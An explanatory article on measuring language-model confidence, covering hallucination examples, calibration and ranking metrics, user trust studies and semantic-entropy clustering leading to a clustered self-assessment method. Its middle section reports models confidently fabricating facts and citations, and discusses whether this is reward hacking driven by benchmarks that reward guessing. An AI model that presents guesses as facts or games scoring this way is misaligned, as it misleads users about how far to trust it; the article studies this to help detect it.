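# Clustered self-assessment: measuring a language model's uncertainty by having it choose among its own answers

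## A plausible false answer, and what a confidence score should say about it

Large language models answer questions by producing text one fragment at a time. They are often right, but their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones, so readers need some other sign of how far to trust an answer. Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to provide one, often as a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a particular answer is to be correct. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) propose having a model choose among several of its own answers and using the probability it gives to an answer as that answer's score.

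In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of the dissertation by Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. All three titles were wrong, as were the years; the dissertation is from 2001. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to doubt it, because each title sounds like a thesis in the field and the year and university make the answer look researched.

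Newer models did no better on a similar test. In November 2025 the same group asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports three different expansions, all wrong. Claude gave the name of an investment fund and the stock exchange that lists it. ChatGPT first said that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but this caveat about the abbreviation gave no hint that the expansion that followed was invented.

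Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Definitions differ slightly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes reserving the word for confident errors, so that a wrong answer with a suitable "I think" attached would count as a hypothesis. The three dissertation titles are hallucinations under either definition.

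### Tokens, probabilities and samples

A model handles text as tokens, short units that are often a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and all the others are much lower, the three probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model adds one token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

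Raw token probabilities are an unreliable guide to truth because each one depends on the tokens before it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong token early in an answer can make all the later ones highly probable. Once the text reads "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine", the word "Learning" is close to certain, even if Kalai's thesis has a different title.

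A program can pick the next token in two common ways. It can take the most probable token at every step, which produces the greedy answer, the one whose confidence Cao and colleagues set out to measure. Or it can draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs may produce different sampled answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the value Cao and colleagues use, the three probabilities above become roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The most probable token is now drawn 87% of the time instead of 67%, although the model and its logits haven't changed. How much sampled answers agree therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses.

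Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation produces a chat-tuned model, the kind most people use. A fluent answer can be false because of how pretraining works. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, explains that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. Chat tuning also changes a model's probabilities, so a result from one kind of model may not hold for the other. Cao and colleagues specify that they used the base versions for two of their three model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3.

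### Uncertainty, confidence and truth

Kalai and colleagues also asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. A bare date has no wording that could reveal it as false, and the three look equally plausible. Their disagreement shows that the model had no settled answer, because it would have repeated one.

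The three dates show that the model is uncertain about the question, since many answers seem possible. This is different from its confidence in one particular answer, though Shorinwa and colleagues note that much of the field uses the two ideas interchangeably. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, produces Canberra in 90% of its samples, Sydney in 8% and Melbourne in 2%. Uncertainty about the question is low, but if the reader is shown Sydney, confidence in that answer should also be low, at about 0.08. A single figure for the question doesn't show which city is the more credible answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, give each distinct answer its own confidence and define the question's confidence as the highest of these. For a greedy answer the two tend to rise and fall together, since the greedy answer is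 usually the one with the highest confidence, which may be why using the terms loosely does little harm in practice.

Nobody can know tomorrow's temperature exactly, however much data they have, because the world itself is uncertain. In the cases that matter here, the answer is fixed and the uncertainty comes entirely from the model. For example, when Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal of the square root of 2, it answered 6, but the correct digit is 5.

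Saying that a model "believes" something about such a digit can be shorthand, as in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), for saying that it can produce the kind of language that a person with that belief would produce. Matta and colleagues instead define a credence, an ideal set of probabilities over the possible answers, and leave open whether any actual model has one. An observer can measure only how often each answer comes up in sampling. Treating those frequencies as the credence assumes that the two coincide at the chosen temperature, and Matta and colleagues say that most work on sampled answers makes this assumption without stating it. By the arithmetic above, if the frequencies match the credence at a temperature of 1, they overstate the probability of the favourite answer at 0.5.

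Even a perfect measure of a model's credence would not show whether its answer is true. A model can be consistent, free of internal doubt, and wrong. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes" and see no remedy for them except more knowledge. Asking the model how confident it is may not help. In an example from Shorinwa and colleagues, a model gave a figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and said it was "100% confident" when asked, but the answer failed a fact-check. Repeated sampling exposes the birthday answers but would not expose an error that the model repeats every time.

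A user wants a confidence score to show how likely an answer is to be true, but everything used to compute the score comes from the model. The only way to test whether it does is to collect scores for many answers, check each answer against the facts, and compare the scores with the results.

### Two ways for a score to be good

That comparison can show whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. Kalai and colleagues use an example from weather forecasting. A minimal demand on a forecaster is that the average forecast match the share of days on which it rains. A stricter demand is that it rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and so on for other forecasts. But where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster can meet even the stricter demand by forecasting 30% every day, which doesn't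 help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

That forecaster cannot rank correct answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every possible acceptance threshold. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) presents the area under it as a bet that, when one correct and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is how often you win that bet, with a tie counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

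Two further measures depend on the actual values of the scores. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between score and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (score − outcome)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bands by score, say ten of equal width. It then averages the gap between each band's average score and its share of correct answers, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. Lower is better for both measures.

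For example, four answers might have scores of 0.9 (correct), 0.8 (wrong), 0.6 (correct) and 0.3 (wrong). Of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one has the higher score in three, so the AUROC is 0.75; the exception is 0.6 against 0.8. The squared gaps between each score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) are 0.01, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09. They average to a Brier score of 0.225, and most of that comes from the wrong answer with a score of 0.8. The table compares these scores with three other sets for the same four answers.

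| Scores (correct, wrong, correct, wrong) | AUROC | Brier score | ECE (ten bands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.400 |
| Halved: 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.244 | 0.450 |
| Constant: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| Crowded: 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.466 | 0.475 |

A method can rank answers well without its scores matching how often the answers are correct, and vice versa. Halving every score doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays at 0.75, but the Brier score rises to about 0.244. The constant score is perfectly calibrated because half the answers are correct, but it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The crowded scores rank the answers perfectly but put the chance of being correct at about 97%, when only half the answers are.

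The ECE of 0.400 in the table's first row is high mostly because, with four answers and ten bands, each answer has a band to itself. Two wide bands would bring it down to 0.15. ECE needs many answers per band to be informative. The Brier score doesn't require a choice of bands, but it combines the two achievements in one figure and depends on how hard the questions are. A constant score equal to a model's accuracy gives a Brier score of 0.25 when half the answers are right and only 0.16 when 80% are, so a low Brier score on easy questions may mostly reflect how easy they are.

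Researchers disagree about whether a confidence score should be judged more on how well it ranks answers or on how well it is calibrated. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, which measures ranking, because the percentages models state are often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of samples comes in coarse steps. ECE and the Brier score would therefore penalise a signal that still orders the answers properly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives calibration more weight, because a model that inflates all its confidences equally keeps its AUROC while its scores become harder to interpret and less useful to anyone deploying it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found poor calibration of this kind in practice, with confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones well but still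 had a high ECE, in evaluations across several model families and tasks.

Whether a confidence score must match real frequencies or only rank answers well depends largely on how it is used. Suppose a correct answer gains one point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth giving when p is greater than L/(1 + L), a rule that Kalai and colleagues use to set thresholds for abstaining. With L at 3, the threshold is 0.75. Someone who applies this rule to the halved scores will reject every answer, including the one that originally had 0.9, because the rule requires scores that match how often answers are right. A developer with a few hundred checked answers can start with scores that only rank answers well, then use the checked answers to rescale them. Rescaling that keeps the order of the scores can't improve a poor ranking,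 which is a reason to think good ranking is harder to achieve than calibration.

Yona and colleagues simulated how many correct answers a model must withhold when its confidence scores rank answers poorly. The simulated model was wrong 25% of the time and had well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71, towards the lower end of the 0.70 to 0.85 that they find typical in the literature on factual questions. To bring its error rate down to 5% by withholding low-scoring answers, it also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them. The exact percentages depend on how the simulation spreads its scores, but good calibration alone seems unlikely to prevent such losses.

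Another weakness of calibration is that it depends on the questions used to measure it. Matta and colleagues observe that scores with no calibration error over a whole benchmark may be badly off within one topic or level of difficulty. A score that is well calibrated on average over general trivia may therefore be unreliable for a user who asks only about rare diseases.

### Saturation

The crowded scores in the table have a perfect AUROC, but it depends on differences of a hundredth. If the scores are rounded to one decimal, all four become 1.0 and AUROC drops to 0.5. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the term saturation for scores that pile up on a few values, typically close to 1, and they show that it happens with real models. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, then asked it whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as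 the score. About a third of all pairs of answers had exactly the same score, and nearly 40% of pairs differed by no more than a thousandth. Any threshold that accepted a useful share of the correct answers also accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones.

The AUROC of those scores was fairly high, at 0.817. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a score can do well by sorting the doubtful answers at the lower end without distinguishing among the answers at the top, where a cautious user would set the threshold. On harder questions, even the AUROC can be low. Matta and colleagues tested a larger Qwen model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, and found that both its stated percentages and its probabilities of "True" were close to certainty whether the answer was right or wrong. The AUROCs were 0.56 and 0.60, not far above guessing.

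Scores based on agreement among samples have a milder form of the same problem. With ten samples, the share that agrees with a given answer can take only eleven values. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that 27% of pairs tied on such a score, and 17% still tied with 100 samples, presumably because on many questions all the samples agree. Rescaling the scores can't break these ties, because equal scores stay equal. Telling apart a right answer and a wrong answer that both score 1 requires further evidence.

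## Why models sound sure when wrong, and what that does to users

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates when asked for Kalai's birthday, though it could have replied "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to both stages of training. Pretraining makes some false statements likely, and developers then rely on tests that score guessing higher than admitting ignorance.

### False facts from pretraining

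A model can learn English spelling because the same rules recur throughout its training text. A person's birthday can't be worked out from such rules or from their name, so if the date is missing from the text, the model has no basis for predicting it. Its training still favours continuing the sentence with something that looks like a date.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. Suppose a test consists half of valid statements and half of plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test: it labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. They prove that

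share of false statements written ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a rough measure of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, the model can do no better than a coin flip on the test, so its error rate is about one half. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. The right-hand side is then nearly 1, so almost every such birthday the model writes will be wrong.

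A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear in the text many times.

These bounds hold even if the training text contains no errors, but they apply only to calibrated models. A program that looked up the answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The theory therefore explains why base models invent facts, but not why they still do so after further training, which is partly meant to stop them from inventing facts.

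### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses L points, the average becomes p − (1 − p)L. The table shows what three guesses would earn.

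| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess with a 20% chance | Guess with a 60% chance | Guess with an 80% chance | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty. As a result, a less reliable model can outscore a more reliable one. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

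The same group tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing hallucination. They had four frontier models from late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. In the results Kalai and colleagues report for GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject the change. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the procedure improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers. Without the procedure, all four scored below zero when a wrong answer lost three points or more, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

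### Is grading really the cause?

The arithmetic shows that guessing is rewarded, but models might guess for other reasons. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training (the training that follows pretraining) to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi preregistered a prediction that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but the prediction failed. Post-trained models might also invent sources because they follow the instruction to provide some. Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", and settling it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

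*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment of that kind, though not on citations. Models got some credit for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards can evidently change how often a model guesses, which makes the incentive account more plausible, though the habit may have first come from somewhere else.

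Others doubt the remedy more than the diagnosis. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) objects that this would change which models developers release, but not what post-training teaches, since rewards based on matching a correct number also give no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. Another objection is commercial. Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, which reposts a summary from *Science*, quotes Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield as saying, "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product." The worry is that people would leave a chatbot that often admitted ignorance.

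A model may also answer when its internal state contains signs that it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten chat-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. Before each reply began, they compared the highest logit among tokens that would start an answer with the highest among tokens that would start an admission of ignorance. The gap separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later components pushed back too weakly to reverse it.

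Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the activity of those parts, and its decisions about when to abstain were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on the gap. This suggests that the model's default behaviour leaves useful information unused, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract a confidence score. But their unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a passage that left the answer out. The signal may be weaker when a model is asked for a dissertation title that exists but that it never learned.

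### Error rates in late 2026

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates at 4% each, so when they don't answer correctly, they almost always give a partial answer or refuse.

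Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and counts refusals as zero, so about 12% of the model's responses are wrong. The remaining 9% are refusals and partial answers. Its hallucination rate, the share of responses that are wrong among those that aren't correct, is therefore roughly 57%. When the model gives a full answer, it is wrong about 13% of the time, which may be the more useful figure for a reader.

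A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model useful. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is so small that it presumably achieves this by declining most questions. The best models have improved a great deal. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, even the best models had net scores only slightly above 0, and the current version has dropped questions that had become too easy. The test's questions are difficult, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower.

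### How readers judge a fluent answer

A wrong answer does less harm if readers can tell that it is doubtful. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 301 people in the United States could tell. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. No participant saw the probability that the model gave to its answer.

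With the models' ordinary explanations, readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' own probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The models therefore had information about their errors that their explanations did not convey. The researchers could not establish that participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did any better than the others.

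On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread across levels of model confidence, which left GPT-3.5 right on only 55% and PaLM 2 on 50%. Someone used to seeing these models do better would have overestimated their accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. All three models are old, and the size of the gap may be different with current ones.

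A model can be guessing on a question that seems easy to the user, so the user's own sense of difficulty is a limited guide to the model's uncertainty. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), which also finds that chat tuning harms calibration, reports only a weak to moderate correlation between models' uncertainty and people's.

Longer explanations raised readers' trust without helping them spot errors. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The barest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers, but their average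 AUROC for spotting errors was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers.

This preference may feed back into training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and that the reward models built from their ratings inherit the bias. Steyvers and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why models write assertively even when the probabilities they assign are low. They also suggest that models do this because, once they have produced an answer, the most probable next text is text that supports it.

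### Whether showing confidence helps

Readers' estimates of the chance that an answer was correct were lowest when the explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". The wording in these experiments was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, so it couldn't help readers find errors. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated wording that reflected the model's confidence, by keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's probability. For all three models, these estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. However, no participant used a system whose hedges were reliable, and over time people might rely on such hedges more or stop noticing them.

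Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and they couldn't look anything up, as a low score should prompt users to do in practice.

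In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct. Each of the model's answers came with a confidence score from either a calibrated or an uncalibrated method. Participants considered the size of the score when deciding whether to follow the model. The researchers call the result preliminary and say more work is needed to separate the effect of calibration from how people use confidence scores in general. If people respond to any score they see, showing an inflated score could do more harm than showing none.

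It is also unclear how a model should express its uncertainty. A number is precise but can sound odd in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Words such as "somewhat sure" sound more natural, but readers may take them to mean different probabilities.

Cao and colleagues describe their score as "human-interpretable" because it is a probability attached to a particular answer, whereas an entropy can't be interpreted as directly. They cite *From Calibration to Collaboration* (2025), in which Devic and colleagues argue that research on model uncertainty should focus more on people. But Cao and colleagues' experiments compare scores with whether answers are correct, and they ran no user study. A well-calibrated probability is probably easier to understand than an entropy, but only a test with people can show whether it leads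 to better decisions.

### When to check an answer

A user who has a calibrated score can work out when checking is worthwhile. Suppose someone asks a model for the publication year of a source. Looking it up takes 6 minutes, and correcting a wrong year later would take 60. If the score is p, using the answer unchecked costs (1 − p) × 60 minutes on average. Checking is better when that is more than 6 minutes, so the user should check any answer with a score below 0.9. At 0.8 the expected cost of not checking is 12 minutes, and at 0.95 it is only 3. In general, with K for the cost of checking and W for the cost of a wrong answer, the rule is to check when

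p < 1 − K/W

The same rule gives the earlier threshold for abstaining, L/(1 + L). Abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less. Setting K = 1 and W = 1 + L gives 1 − 1/(1 + L), which equals L/(1 + L).

The rule assumes that checking always reveals an error in time. If checking catches only 80% of errors, it is less useful, and the threshold in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.875. A user who can't judge the evidence, like many of the participants in the experiments above, may catch far fewer, so checking may not be worthwhile even for quite doubtful answers.

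Miscalibration can waste more time. If a user accepts 100 answers because each scores 0.95, above the threshold, and 95 are correct, the user loses 300 minutes to the five errors, half the time needed to check all 100 answers. If only 80 are correct, the user loses 1,200 minutes, and checking every answer would have saved ten hours.

High stakes raise the threshold into the range where scores are least informative. If a wrong answer would waste 100 hours and a check still takes 6 minutes, the threshold is 0.999. Saturation makes right and wrong answers hard to tell apart there, and it would take thousands of graded answers to establish that a score of 0.999 means one error in a thousand. With stakes this high, the user should check every answer.

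## When two sampled answers count as the same answer

DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Kalai's birthday were easy to compare because they were three different dates. Sampled answers are usually harder to compare because the same answer can be worded in different ways. For example, a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" in one sample and "It's Paris" in the next. A program that compares strings of text would count these as two different answers.

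*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) shows how much this can distort entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as probability spreads over more outcomes. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the strings is still 0.94, but combining the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33.

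### Testing a pair in both directions

Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as the same if each follows from the other. They test this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts and labels the pair as entailment (the second follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. They use DeBERTa-large, which has about 1.5 billion parameters and is much smaller than most of the models whose answers it compares.

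The program first puts the question in front of each answer, because a short answer like "Paris" makes no claim by itself. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris." The program then runs the NLI model on the two texts in both orders and counts the answers as the same only if both runs return "entailment".

To form clusters, the program takes the answers one at a time. The first answer starts a cluster and becomes its representative. Each later answer joins the first cluster whose representative it matches, or starts a new cluster if it matches none. Ten answers that all agree need nine comparisons this way, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. The shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

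*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) still used this procedure in November 2026. Other researchers use a larger language model to compare the answers. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a version in which the model gives a yes-or-no judgment on whether two answers agree, and a new answer joins the cluster it matches best instead of the first one it matches.

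### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the clusters:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of cluster c. If token probabilities are available, a program can add the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and rescale the totals to sum to 1. For models that return only text, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a discrete version in which p(c) is the share of samples in the cluster. The paper reports that this version performs about as well.

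Suppose someone asks a model where the Eiffel Tower is and draws six answers: "Paris", "It's in Paris", "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", "Rome", "It's in Rome" and "Berlin". Clustering gives Paris three answers, Rome two and Berlin one, so the discrete version gives

SE = −(½ ln ½ + ⅓ ln ⅓ + ⅙ ln ⅙) ≈ 0.347 + 0.366 + 0.299 ≈ 1.01 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Counting every string separately gives an entropy of ln 6, or about 1.79 nats, the highest value possible with six samples. This method would give the same value if all six answers named Paris in different words, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

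Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without clustering. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers to each TriviaQA question and found that they formed 1.89 clusters on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of clusters alone predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

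The result depends on the sampling temperature and the number of samples. A low temperature gives more accurate but less varied answers, and Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, between the extremes they tried. Ten samples can easily miss answers that the model gives only occasionally. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared small samples with sets of 100 and found that discrete semantic entropy from small samples was too low on average.

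McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that ecologists have the same problem when a survey misses rare species. A classic remedy, the Good–Turing estimate, takes the share of samples whose type has appeared exactly once as the chance that the next sample will be of a new type. In the Eiffel Tower example, only Berlin has appeared exactly once, so the chance that a seventh answer names a fourth city is roughly one in six. McCabe and colleagues used this idea to estimate how many distinct answers a model could give, including those not yet seen. On models of up to 12 billion parameters, that estimate alone flagged wrong answers as well as or better than most of the more complicated measures they tried.

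### Confidence in one answer

If Rome had three votes and Paris two, the semantic entropy would still be 1.01 nats, because it depends only on cluster sizes. Like any single number assigned to a question, it doesn't show which answer to believe.

Self-consistency gives each answer its own score, the share of samples that agree with it:

confidence = (samples in the answer's cluster) / (all samples)

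Paris scores 0.50, Rome 0.33 and Berlin 0.17. If the greedy answer is "Rome", the user sees 0.33, and swapping the votes for Paris and Rome would raise that to 0.50. Like semantic entropy, this score doesn't help detect a wrong answer that every sample repeats.

Self-consistency can work where asking the model about its answer fails. Matta and colleagues drew 16 samples per SimpleQA question from a Qwen model and had a language model group them. The share of agreeing samples had an AUROC of 0.825, while the model's stated percentages and its probabilities of "True" were barely better than guessing. In a separate test, however, rephrasing a question without changing its meaning moved the self-consistency score by 0.16 on average, a large shift for someone who checks every answer below a fixed threshold.

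### Measures that allow partial agreement

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers is the same. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) give the example of a model asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, which might answer "Olympia" or "Greece". Neither decision seems right here, because the two answers are neither the same nor completely different. Lin and colleagues therefore keep the NLI model's probabilities instead of turning them into a decision. They treat the answers as points in a network, weight the link between each pair by the probability of entailment averaged over both directions, and compute three measures from the network.

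Deg, short for degree, adds up the weights of an answer's links, including a link of weight 1 to itself, and divides by the number of answers. If every weight were 0 or 1, this would be self-consistency, and a Paris answer in the example would score 3/6, or 0.5. With intermediate weights, an answer also gets partial credit for other answers that partly agree with it. Deg can also measure uncertainty about the whole question, as the average distance between answers, where distance is 1 minus the weight.

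EigV estimates how many different meanings there are and allows fractions. It uses the eigenvalues λₖ of the graph Laplacian, a matrix L built from the weights W and the degrees D:

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

When every weight is 0 or 1, each cluster contributes one eigenvalue of 0, and all the other eigenvalues are 1. EigV then equals the number of clusters, which is three in the Eiffel Tower example. For two answers linked with weight w, the formula reduces to 1 + (1 − w)/(1 + w). This gives two meanings if w is 0, one if w is 1, and about 1.33 if w is 0.5, as it might be for "Olympia" and "Greece".

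Ecc, short for eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix as coordinates, so that similar answers lie close together. An answer far from the centre gets low confidence. The spread of all the answers measures uncertainty about the question. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that this spread is small when the samples lie close together and large when some are outliers. EigV gives one score per question, whereas Deg and Ecc can also score individual answers.

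The three measures performed similarly in Lin and colleagues' experiments. With one model on TriviaQA, keeping only the half of questions that Deg rated most certain raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. But the raw values of Deg and Ecc aren't probabilities that an answer is correct, so they need rescaling before users see them.

How the researchers judged similarity between answers mattered more than which of the three uncertainty measures they used. Entailment was a better test of similarity than the absence of contradiction. When they asked a model why the plague of Athens was so devastating, its ten answers included "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of the answers contradicted one another, so the contradiction-based measure showed low uncertainty even though most of the answers were worthless.

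### Hard pairs

If the question is where the Eiffel Tower is, "Paris" entails "France" but not the reverse, so the two-way test separates them even though both are true. In one of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that matches two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule groups "France" with "Paris". Cao and colleagues also merge some pairs that would fail the two-way test.

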